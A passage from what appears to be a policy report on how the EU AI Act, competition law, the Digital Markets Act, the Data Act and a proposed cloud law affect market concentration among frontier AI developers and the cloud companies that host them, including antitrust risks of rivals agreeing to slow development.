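If everyone must comply, the small developer loses money and closes, and some of its customers go to the large one. An exemption prevents that but gives the small developer a reason to stay small. A bigger training run might take it over the threshold and raise its profit before compliance to €1.5 million. After paying €1 million to comply, it would keep €0.5 million, which is less than it earns now.

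A fixed cost also deters companies that have not yet entered the market. Let $K$ be the yearly fixed cost of competing, apart from compliance, and let $\Pi$ be the total yearly profit available in the market before anyone pays fixed costs. If similar firms keep entering until each only just covers its costs, the number of firms is

$$n = \frac{\Pi}{K + F}$$

A market for small apps where $\Pi$ is €10 million and $K$ is €1 million supports ten firms. A compliance cost $F$ of €1 million cuts that to five and doubles the concentration index from 1,000 to 2,000. If $\Pi$ and $K$ are a thousand times larger, which is closer to the scale of frontier models, and $F$ stays the same, the market still supports almost exactly ten firms. The effect on competition therefore depends on how large $F$ is compared with the other fixed costs of operating in the market.

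### What happened after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is the best-studied precedent. Like the AI Act, it covers foreign companies that serve Europeans. Its fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022, *Privacy & market concentration*) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Their software visited more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, as if from France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 15 percent fewer suppliers, and the concentration index had risen 17 percent, from 146 to 171. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and dropped one kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index would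 have fallen slightly.

Most of this effect was gone by the end of 2018. Sites were using as many suppliers as before and overall concentration was back to its old level, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have gone back to their old suppliers when they saw that no one was being fined. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, which could explain some of the rebound.

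*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after it and found that concentration rose much less, by 1.7 percent. Google lost business, but most of its rivals lost relatively more. Its overall share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent, with gains of 0.4 points in advertising and 1.4 points in visitor statistics, though it lost share in video players. The two studies probably differ in part because this study's data came from servers in California, which would miss changes that sites made only for European visitors. The data end in November 2018, so they cannot show whether Google kept its gains.

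Neither study shows that small suppliers failed because they could not afford to comply. Websites chose which suppliers to use, and a well-known one may have seemed safer because under the GDPR a site can share responsibility for what its suppliers do with visitors' data. Customers could favour large AI developers for a similar reason. A hospital might prefer OpenAI to a start-up because, if the Commission withdrew the start-up's model, the hospital would lose whatever it had built on it. But the AI Act places the duties for a model on its developer instead of sharing them with customers, so I expect customers to have less reason to drop small suppliers.

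The evidence on entry and exit comes from phone apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, but they accounted for only about 3 percent of usage. The fall in new apps matters more. Entry dropped by 47 percent, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, so the missing apps included many that people would have wanted. Entry was still low in 2020.

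The study has no control group, because apps outside Europe reacted too. Google was clearing old and low-quality apps from its store at the time, and Apple's store had no comparable wave of exits, so the law probably caused only part of them. The evidence that the law reduced entry is stronger, because entry fell in both stores. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

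An app can cost very little to make, so even a modest $F$ can exceed $K$. The same is true of many small products built on AI models, but not of frontier models. The app study therefore provides little evidence about whether the AI Act will reduce the number of companies that train frontier models.

### What compliance costs a frontier developer

The most detailed estimate for frontier models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by a non-profit that works on AI policy. It assumes that each model needs five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 of documentation and quality management. It compares these costs with the investment needed to build the model, including chip purchases. The third column below shows the sums of the memo's components.

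| Training compute | Investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost grows by only about 70 percent. Compliance therefore takes up a larger share of smaller developers' investment, but the share is small even for them.

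These figures are probably too low. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and it wrote before negotiators had agreed on the final law, though it based its estimates on the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version under negotiation. It did not estimate the cost of protecting a model from theft, which the Act now requires and could easily cost more than the testing. It also put an outside evaluation of a 10^25 FLOP model at about €138,000. Anthropic now gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and at the salaries in the memo, six people would cost between €1.2 million and €2.5 million a year. The law does not require this arrangement, but it gives an idea of what thorough outside testing costs.

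The development cost used as the denominator matters even more. A developer that rents its chips spends far less than €234 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million hours on an H100 chip working at 40 percent of its rated speed, which comes to €14 million at an assumed rental price of €2 an hour. Adding the memo's figure of €41 million for a year of staff brings the total to €55 million, excluding failed runs and experiments. The compliance cost is then 1.8 percent of the development cost instead of 0.42 percent.

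If compliance cost ten times the memo's estimate, or €14 million, it would equal 18 percent of that spending for the developer that rents its chips and only just crosses the threshold, which might well put off an investor. For a leading developer it would still be small. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for this year's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Compliance would take between 1 and 2 percent of a billion-dollar programme.

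Challengers just above the threshold therefore have the most to fear from compliance costs. Costs on this scale are unlikely to determine how many companies compete at the frontier, where chips and data matter far more. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's early work, names the cost of computing and the quantity of data needed as the main causes of concentration.

Established developers may have another advantage that comes more from experience than size. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety measures in the third draft of the Code with the published policies and practices of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company that already does what a measure requires pays little extra to comply, whereas a newcomer has to build the process from nothing, though it can read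 the leaders' safety frameworks for free and copy them.

The copyright rules may favour early developers too. Economic Policy cites an estimate that 79 percent of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawler. A new developer that respects such blocks has less data to train on than a company that collected the same sites before they blocked crawlers, and an exemption for small firms would not give it the missing pages.

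### Companies that build on someone else's model

For companies downstream of the developers, the estimated costs are much larger relative to their size. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17 percent of an AI system's cost, or up to €400,000 for some types. The 17 percent figure dates from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, Germany's statistical office estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost roughly $600,000, plus another $100,000 a year afterwards. A start-up with $2 million in annual sales would spend 30 percent of a year's revenue on the initial cost alone.

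These are forecasts of what firms will pay, and nobody can check them against actual costs before the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. The forecasts also cover only high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring. A company that sells a writing assistant has much lighter duties.

Lawmakers have tried to reduce the burden with the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. It extended several measures for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger companies, as CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026) reports. These measures, which include simpler technical documentation, mainly help firms that make AI systems. The extra duties for frontier models depend on the model, not the size of the company, so a laboratory with 50 employees that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP still has to evaluate and secure it.

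#### When changing a model makes a company its provider

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. If each of them took on all the duties of a developer, thousands of small firms would face compliance costs. In its preliminary guidelines, the Commission called this a "difficult question with potentially large economic implications", as PYMNTS noted.

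Under the final guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields. At the rental price assumed above, a third of 10^25 FLOP costs almost €5 million, far more than the few thousand euros a firm might spend on fine-tuning.

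A company whose changes to a model cross the threshold usually has to document only those changes. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. This could affect a European company that cannot afford to train a model from scratch and instead heavily retrains a large open-weight one, which is one of the cheaper ways to challenge the leading developers.

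Because the threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, it is higher for larger models. A company that uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^25 becomes a provider, but a company that uses the same amount on a model trained with 10^26 does not, although the second result is probably more capable. A lower fraction would catch more of these cases. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers a threshold of 15 percent and estimates that crossing it would cost more than $15 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Only large organisations could afford that, so the stricter threshold would still spare small firms.

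According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the original developer's later changes do not count as a new model, however large they are. This advantage is limited because the developer already has duties for the model it is changing.

### Two ways a compute threshold can go wrong

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP exempts most small developers without any test of their revenue or headcount. Regulators like it because a developer can calculate its compute before training begins, but compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

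The threshold can miss capable models trained efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, competed with leading American models of the time. DeepSeek reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each one. The rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$ gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as carrying systemic risk, but it must first identify the model and justify the designation, whereas a developer above the threshold must notify the Commission itself.

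A fixed compute threshold can also burden companies that pose little danger. In late 2023, The Future Society counted two privately developed models between 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4's level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by early 2025. As chips improve and the leading developers train larger models, a fixed threshold increasingly covers the companies behind them. Those companies' models cost less to train, so the same duties take a bigger share of their budgets.

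Technical progress makes both errors worse. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. If the saving comes from cheaper chips, the new model uses as much compute as the original, so a company with a modest budget can exceed the compute threshold. If it comes from better training methods, the new model needs less compute and may fall below the threshold despite having the same abilities.

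Raising the threshold would help developers behind the leaders but exempt more capable models. Tying it to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of that run's compute, would keep it aimed at the leaders. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a rival builds a better one, so a fixed threshold suits that kind of danger. A moving threshold suits a law aimed at the power of the biggest firms. The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a moving threshold, but several of the risks it is supposed to control do not depend on how a model compares with others.

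The 10^25 FLOP threshold probably stops few challengers. A developer that goes from 9 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP spends about €15 million more on rented chips, far more than The Future Society's figure of €1 million for compliance. Legal uncertainty may deter developers more than compliance costs do. The maximum fine for a small developer is €15 million, about as much as the extra chips, and nobody knows how strictly the Commission will apply the rules. No developer is known to have stayed just below the threshold to avoid the rules, though a company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

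### Regulation as a barrier to rivals

People have suspected large developers of wanting costly rules since at least May 2023, when Sam Altman asked US senators for an agency to license the most capable models. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

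A large company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. In the example at the start of this section's table, the large developer pays €1 million to comply, while the small one closes and leaves €10 million of sales behind. The large developer's profit margin is 20 percent, so it gains overall if it wins more than half of those sales. If a hundred such rivals closed, it would need to win just over 0.5 percent of their combined sales.

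This works only if the rule drives rivals out. Compliance costs of 1 or 2 percent will not remove Google or Anthropic from OpenAI's market, and very small competitors are below the threshold. Altman also told the senators in 2023 that the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects. By May 2025 he was warning that a duty to get government approval before release would be disastrous. In Brussels the largest developers asked for a weaker Code, and Meta wanted the whole Act paused, so they showed little sign of seeing the Act as a useful barrier.

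Large developers opposed the EU's rules but could still benefit from them. There is little evidence, though, that they sought the rules to keep rivals out.

Open-weight developers object more specifically that the duties suit companies that keep their models on servers they control, where they can watch for misuse and correct faults. A developer that has published its model's parameters cannot see how others use them, which makes monitoring and reporting incidents harder however much money it has. The exemption for open models doesn't help at the frontier because it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Below that level, according to PPC Land, it excludes any developer that charges for commercial use or collects personal data in return for access, unless the data are used only for security. Start-ups have to earn money, so the exemption is most useful to universities and to companies that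 profit from other business.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Mistral, a much smaller company that also publishes open-weight models, signed, even though its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that month in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. This is the opposite of what one would expect if compliance costs had decided who signed.

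## Competition rules for the cloud companies that host models

Frontier developers spend far more on chips than on compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, chiefly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These cloud companies can influence where a model runs, which customers it reaches and how fast its developer grows, and all three also build their own models. The EU has several competition tools that could limit this influence, though lawmakers designed none of them for frontier models.

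### How a host gains influence

A host often begins by investing in the developer, which then spends much of the money on the host's servers. Suppose a host invests $4 billion and gets $3 billion back as payment for computing that costs it $1.8 billion to supply. Its net cost for $4 billion of shares is $2.8 billion. An investor without data centres would pay the full $4 billion, so cloud companies can outbid almost anyone.

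In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the developers had committed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The partnerships also gave the cloud companies consultation or exclusivity rights, and some could see sensitive technical and business information about developers they compete with.

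Each of the three hosts also controls a sales channel, a marketplace where businesses can rent models from several developers. A hospital that already keeps its records on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can add a model to its existing contract, which is much easier than vetting a new supplier. The host decides which models to list and how prominently, and can put its own models next to a rival's.

Changing cloud companies can be expensive for a developer, even though the model itself is easy to move. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which would cost $100 to transfer at an assumed fee of $0.05 per gigabyte. Ten petabytes of training data would cost $500,000. The developer may also have to rewrite software for a different kind of chip and find another company with enough free chips. The biggest obstacle is that it may have promised to buy computing for years ahead,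 and it owes that money whether or not it stays.

### Who hosts OpenAI and Anthropic now

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2024, but in late 2025 it gave up even its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

OpenAI and Microsoft loosened the terms of their partnership again in April 2026. Under the agreement described in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains its "primary" cloud partner, and new products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

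OpenAI had commercial reasons to want an end to Microsoft's exclusivity. Its chief revenue officer complained in an April memo that the partnership limited its reach among business customers, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that expanded OpenAI's $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services.

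Cloud companies and model developers now depend on each other. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11 percent of its total sales, while its stake in OpenAI fell to 24 percent from about 27 percent a year earlier. A host that cut off a customer of that size would badly hurt its own business.

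Anthropic has spread its hosting across rival cloud companies. Amazon, its main cloud and training partner, had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024. Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights or a board seat. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Claude is therefore on sale in all three companies' cloud marketplaces.

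Developers have largely negotiated their way out of the exclusive partnerships of 2024, without any order from a competition authority. But they moved among the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, and a developer that leaves one will probably end up with another.

### Hosts under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a cloud company that runs someone else's model and sells access to it does not become the model's provider, so the developer keeps the duties for general-purpose models. The cloud company would take on a provider's duties if it retrained the model enough to cross the one-third threshold. If it builds a product on the model, it has the separate duties that apply to AI systems. The Act's rules for distributors apply to systems rather than models.

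The AI Act's chapter on models affects cloud hosts mostly through their contracts with developers. The developer of a model with systemic risk must secure the physical infrastructure the model runs on, so it needs suitable guarantees from its host. It presumably also needs the host's agreement before the AI Office's evaluators can inspect the servers. Cloud companies have their own duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, but those duties protect the service against intrusion and failure and have little to do with what a customer's model can do.

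A host can often tell that a customer is running a very large training run, sometimes before anyone else outside the developer knows, but the EU AI Act does not require it to tell the AI Office. The US has considered a similar duty. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers.

The other gap is that the Commission can order a provider to take a model off the market, but the chapter gives it no matching power over hosts. If a developer outside Europe ignored the Commission, a data centre in Frankfurt could keep serving its open-weight model while officials looked for another law to use. A host with a reputation to protect would probably cooperate voluntarily.

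### Merger control

The EU Merger Regulation applies when one company gains control of another on a lasting basis. Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence, for example by vetoing the budget or appointing the management. The companies must also meet turnover thresholds, which usually require at least two of them to each have EU sales of more than €250 million.

A minority investment in a developer falls outside EU merger review if it does not give the investor lasting control. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired such control of OpenAI, so the Commission could not review its investment. The turnover thresholds for merger review would have been another obstacle, because OpenAI had almost no sales when Microsoft first invested in 2019.

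A looser test might not have changed the outcome. British law lets the competition authority review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, which is less than control. In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, and closed the case. It had already cleared Google's partnership with Anthropic because it found no material influence, and Amazon's because it fell below the authority's size thresholds.

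In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI developer, and licensed its models without buying the company. The European Commission considered this a merger, and seven member states asked it to investigate even though the deal fell below the EU's thresholds for merger review. In September the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a cancer-testing company, that member states cannot refer deals to the Commission if they have no power to review those deals themselves. The seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter.

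The Commission has not blocked or attached conditions to any of the hosts' investments in OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft's share is shrinking and its exclusive rights are gone, so the argument that it controls OpenAI is weaker than it was in 2024. A host's influence comes from a set of contracts, whereas merger control applies to something closer to ownership.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has either a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Fines for breaches can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, compared with 3 percent under the AI Act's rules for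 models.

Cloud computing is on the DMA's list of services, but the Commission had not designated any cloud service by early December 2026. The difficulty is the user thresholds, because millions of people may use a bank's app that runs on AWS without being AWS customers. In 2023 the big cloud companies told the Commission that they did not meet the thresholds, according to a Commission staff paper published by the Council of the EU. Manganelli (2026), in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, argues that the more basic problem is that the DMA assumes a platform with businesses on one side and consumers on the other, while a cloud is closer to a supplier at one end of a production chain.

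The Commission can designate a company below the thresholds if its service is an important gateway and its position is entrenched. It opened investigations of AWS and Azure on that basis on 18 November 2025, and in June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both qualify. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites high switching costs and describes the two companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Their deals with OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore part of the case for designation.

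The Commission had hoped to finish within 12 months but did not. Bloomberg's sources expected a decision in November, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*, and Reuters' sources later expected one in the coming weeks. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) still described designation as expected on 6 December. Once designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply.

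Designation as a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) would limit a cloud company's ability to favour its own services and lock in customers. It would also bar the company from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them, which would matter to a developer that rents servers from a rival. The DMA protects business users established in the EU, so it could help the French developer Mistral but would probably not cover an American developer's contract to train its model in an American data centre.

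The investigations don't cover Google Cloud, although Google owns more AI compute than anyone and hosts Anthropic. AWS has about 30 percent of the European cloud market and Azure 25 percent, with Google third, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Microsoft has complained about the omission, and its complaint is reasonable for AI, since general cloud sales are a poor measure of who hosts frontier models.

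In a third investigation, the Commission is examining whether the DMA's obligations, written mostly for app stores and search engines, can deal with bundling, unfair contract terms and poor compatibility between clouds. Its report is due by May 2027 and may propose changes to the rules.

#### What the 2026 review found on AI

The European Commission's first review of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026), concludes that the law needs no amendment for now but names AI and cloud computing as priorities. It leaves open whether some AI services should count as "virtual assistants", a category the DMA already lists.

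Many respondents wanted the rules to go further. Some asked for a new category for AI models and chatbots, and a few suggested requiring gatekeepers to hand over model parameters. Gatekeepers and their allies replied that competition in AI is strong and that it is too early to intervene. The lead in AI models has changed hands often, which gives their argument some support, but this evidence does not apply to hosting.

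For now, the DMA applies to AI mainly where a gatekeeper builds it into a product that the Commission has already designated. Microsoft, for example, let users reassign the Copilot key on their keyboards to another company's assistant. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android's features to competing developers and share search data with competitors, possibly including chatbot providers. These measures could win rival assistants more users, but they do not address who owns the servers.

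### The Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of any cloud company, regardless of its size or dominance, the right to switch to another provider. The notice period can be at most two months. The host must then complete the move within 30 days or explain why it needs longer, up to a maximum of seven months. From 12 January 2027, hosts may no longer charge for switching, including for transferring the data out.

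This is a real help to a European start-up that rents a few servers, but for a frontier developer it removes the smallest cost of leaving, the $500,000 in the example above, and leaves the purchase commitments in place. The Act still lets a host charge a penalty when a customer ends a fixed-term contract early. Its ban on switching charges also exempts services built mainly to one customer's specifications, which might well include a giant training cluster designed for a single developer. Like the DMA, the Act protects customers in the EU.

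National authorities enforce the Data Act, and there is no landmark decision yet to show how strictly they will read these exceptions.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Article 102 of the EU treaty, the oldest of the available tools, has produced the fastest result so far. It prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. The Commission has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and prove the abuse, which usually takes years. It can impose interim measures sooner if there appears at first sight to be a breach and competition faces serious and irreparable harm.

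In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would ban general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp starting on 15 January 2026, leaving only its own. The European Commission opened a case in December and threatened an interim order in February. Meta then let rivals back in for a fee (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU moves to force Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access*). The Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban.

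On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp on the old terms. The order lasts until the case ends or until June 2029 at the latest, and Meta could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). Meta said it would appeal, and objected that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other giants use a paid product for free. The objection is not absurd, since half of the complainants were American AI companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition*. But smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke had lost access too.

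The Commission has since published the full decision. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their traffic strained Meta's systems (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

The emergency order came six months after the case opened, while the cloud investigations have lasted more than a year without a final decision. A developer suddenly cut off by its host could ask for the same kind of order. It would first have to show that the host is dominant, which is harder to show for AWS, with 30 percent of its market, than for Europe's most popular messaging app.

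### The proposed cloud law

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. It responds to a shortage of data centres in the EU and dependence on foreign cloud companies, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The proposal would speed up permits for data centres and set four levels of "sovereignty" that public bodies would use when buying cloud services. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* gives the requirements and the share of government data the Commission expects at each level.

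| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in European data centres | 70% |
| 2 | No foreign government can shut the service off remotely | 20% |
| 3 | Host based and controlled in the EU, with staff who are EU nationals | 9% |
| 4 | Further requirements, extending to hardware | About 1% |

American hosts can easily meet the first level, and already sell "sovereign" European versions of their clouds. Only the top two levels, which cover about a tenth of government data, clearly reserve business for European companies. Those companies have 13 percent of the EU market, while AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together have about 70 percent. The contracts would help the European companies but would not transform the market. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion 2026), written with Zuzanna Warso of the digital-rights group Open Future,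 concludes that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo.

The faster permits could even strengthen the Americans, because the draft does not restrict who may build the data centres.

Parliament's two lead negotiators want to go further. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) notes that their November draft report would bring in accredited auditors to prevent "sovereignty washing". techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* adds that private companies in critical sectors would have to assess whether their most important activities need level 2 or above. That would give European hosts many more potential customers, but it would also raise costs. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that a study by the think tank ECIPE estimates the cost of the Commission's proposal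 at €115 billion over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. A trade association that includes Amazon and Google paid for the study, and up to €80 billion of its total comes from assuming that the rules spread to the private sector.

Running a closed American model in a fully European data centre would not give Europe control of it. While the American order was in force in June, a European host could have kept Fable 5 running only if it had held the parameters and been free to ignore Anthropic. Sovereignty requirements therefore favour both European developers, such as Mistral, and open-weight models, which a European company can run without asking the developer. The same choice of models arises for public data centres, which are a separate EU programme.

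### Which tools could change who hosts

| Tool | Strongest remedy | Could it change who hosts frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Block a deal or make the buyer sell | Yes, but only if a host takes control of a developer |
| Digital Markets Act | Forced sale of part of the business after repeated breaches | In theory, after at least three breaches in eight years |
| Article 102 | Break-up, if lesser remedies would not work | In theory; the Commission nearly always prefers rules of conduct |
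| Data Act | Fines and a right to leave | No, though it makes leaving cheaper for small customers |
| Proposed cloud law | Exclusion from some public contracts | For a small part of the European market |

Nearly everything the Commission has done regulates conduct. It has told Meta whom to admit to WhatsApp, and may soon tell Amazon and Microsoft how to treat customers who want to leave. Such rules are useful because a developer that can move to another host can resist its current host's demands, but they depend on another host having enough capacity. A right to leave AWS does little for a developer that needs a million chips if only four other companies have them, and competition decisions cannot create more chips.

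Merger control would matter most if a host tried to buy outright one of the developers whose models it hosts. The Commission could block the purchase if the developer's European sales were large enough, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's surely are now.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Competition law can also hinder safety. Several developers might each be willing to delay a dangerous model if the others did the same, but competition authorities exist to prevent agreements such as a promise among rivals to hold back a product.

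On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of paying users across the United States. They allege that the companies illegally made an agreement that reduced the value of their subscriptions.

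The plaintiffs suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google object to "collective restraint" by the companies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accept each company's right to slow down alone. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

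The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Four executives who say in public that slowing down would be wise may not have promised one another anything. If they did agree, though, the agreement may still be illegal even if their intentions were good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the argument that competition would endanger public safety.

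Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman answered that companies need not wait for one (Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). They may both be right, because the risk depends on what the companies agree. Under EU law it would look roughly like this:

| Agreement between developers | Risk under EU competition law |
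|---|---|
| Warn one another about security flaws and incidents | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and launch dates |
| Write common safety tests | Low, if any developer can take part and use the tests |
| Hold back any model that fails a common test | Uncertain |
| Cap the size of training runs or delay all releases | High |

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, specifically including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike a safety pact, this agreement made products worse for the public, but the case shows that an agreement can be illegal even if it doesn't mention prices.

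An agreement can still be lawful if it brings a benefit such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of that benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. An agreement to hold back models that help people make biological weapons has a decent chance of qualifying, since consumers would be safer and developers could still compete on everything else. An agreement to slow down AI development in general would be harder to defend.

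To meet the necessity condition, the companies would have to show that none of them could have stopped alone. In July 2026, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The American plaintiffs cite it as an early sign of collusion, but in Brussels it would be some of the best evidence that a joint agreement was necessary.

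A law would remove most of the uncertainty, because companies that obey a legal limit have not made an agreement with one another. Without a law, the Commission can give companies informal guidance on a planned agreement, as it did in 2025 for container-terminal operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together. The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the competition rules, so it could assess an agreement's safety case and its effect on competition together. Developers would have to submit a specific text that states the danger, sets a test and gives an end date for the restriction.

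## Public computing and jointly owned models

Instead of regulating the companies, states can build their own AI capacity, so that a university, ministry or start-up can manage without OpenAI's models or Amazon's servers. States can share computing power, pay for a model, or jointly own a developer that competes at the frontier.

| Decision | Shared computing | Publicly funded model | Joint frontier developer |
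|---|---|---|---|
| What to train | Each user, within its allotted time | The funder and its research team | Member states and the managers they appoint |
| With what safeguards | Each user | The research team | The same managers, under the members' oversight |
| When to release | Each user | The funder and the team | The members or their managers |
| Who gets access | A public body allots computing time, not models | Anyone, if the model is open-weight | The members |
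| Where it runs | Data centres with public support | Anywhere, if the model is open-weight | The members' data centres, if they have enough |

OpenAI and Google would still make all decisions about their own models. Public capacity reduces their control only if it gives users an alternative good enough to choose.

### The EU's factories and gigafactories

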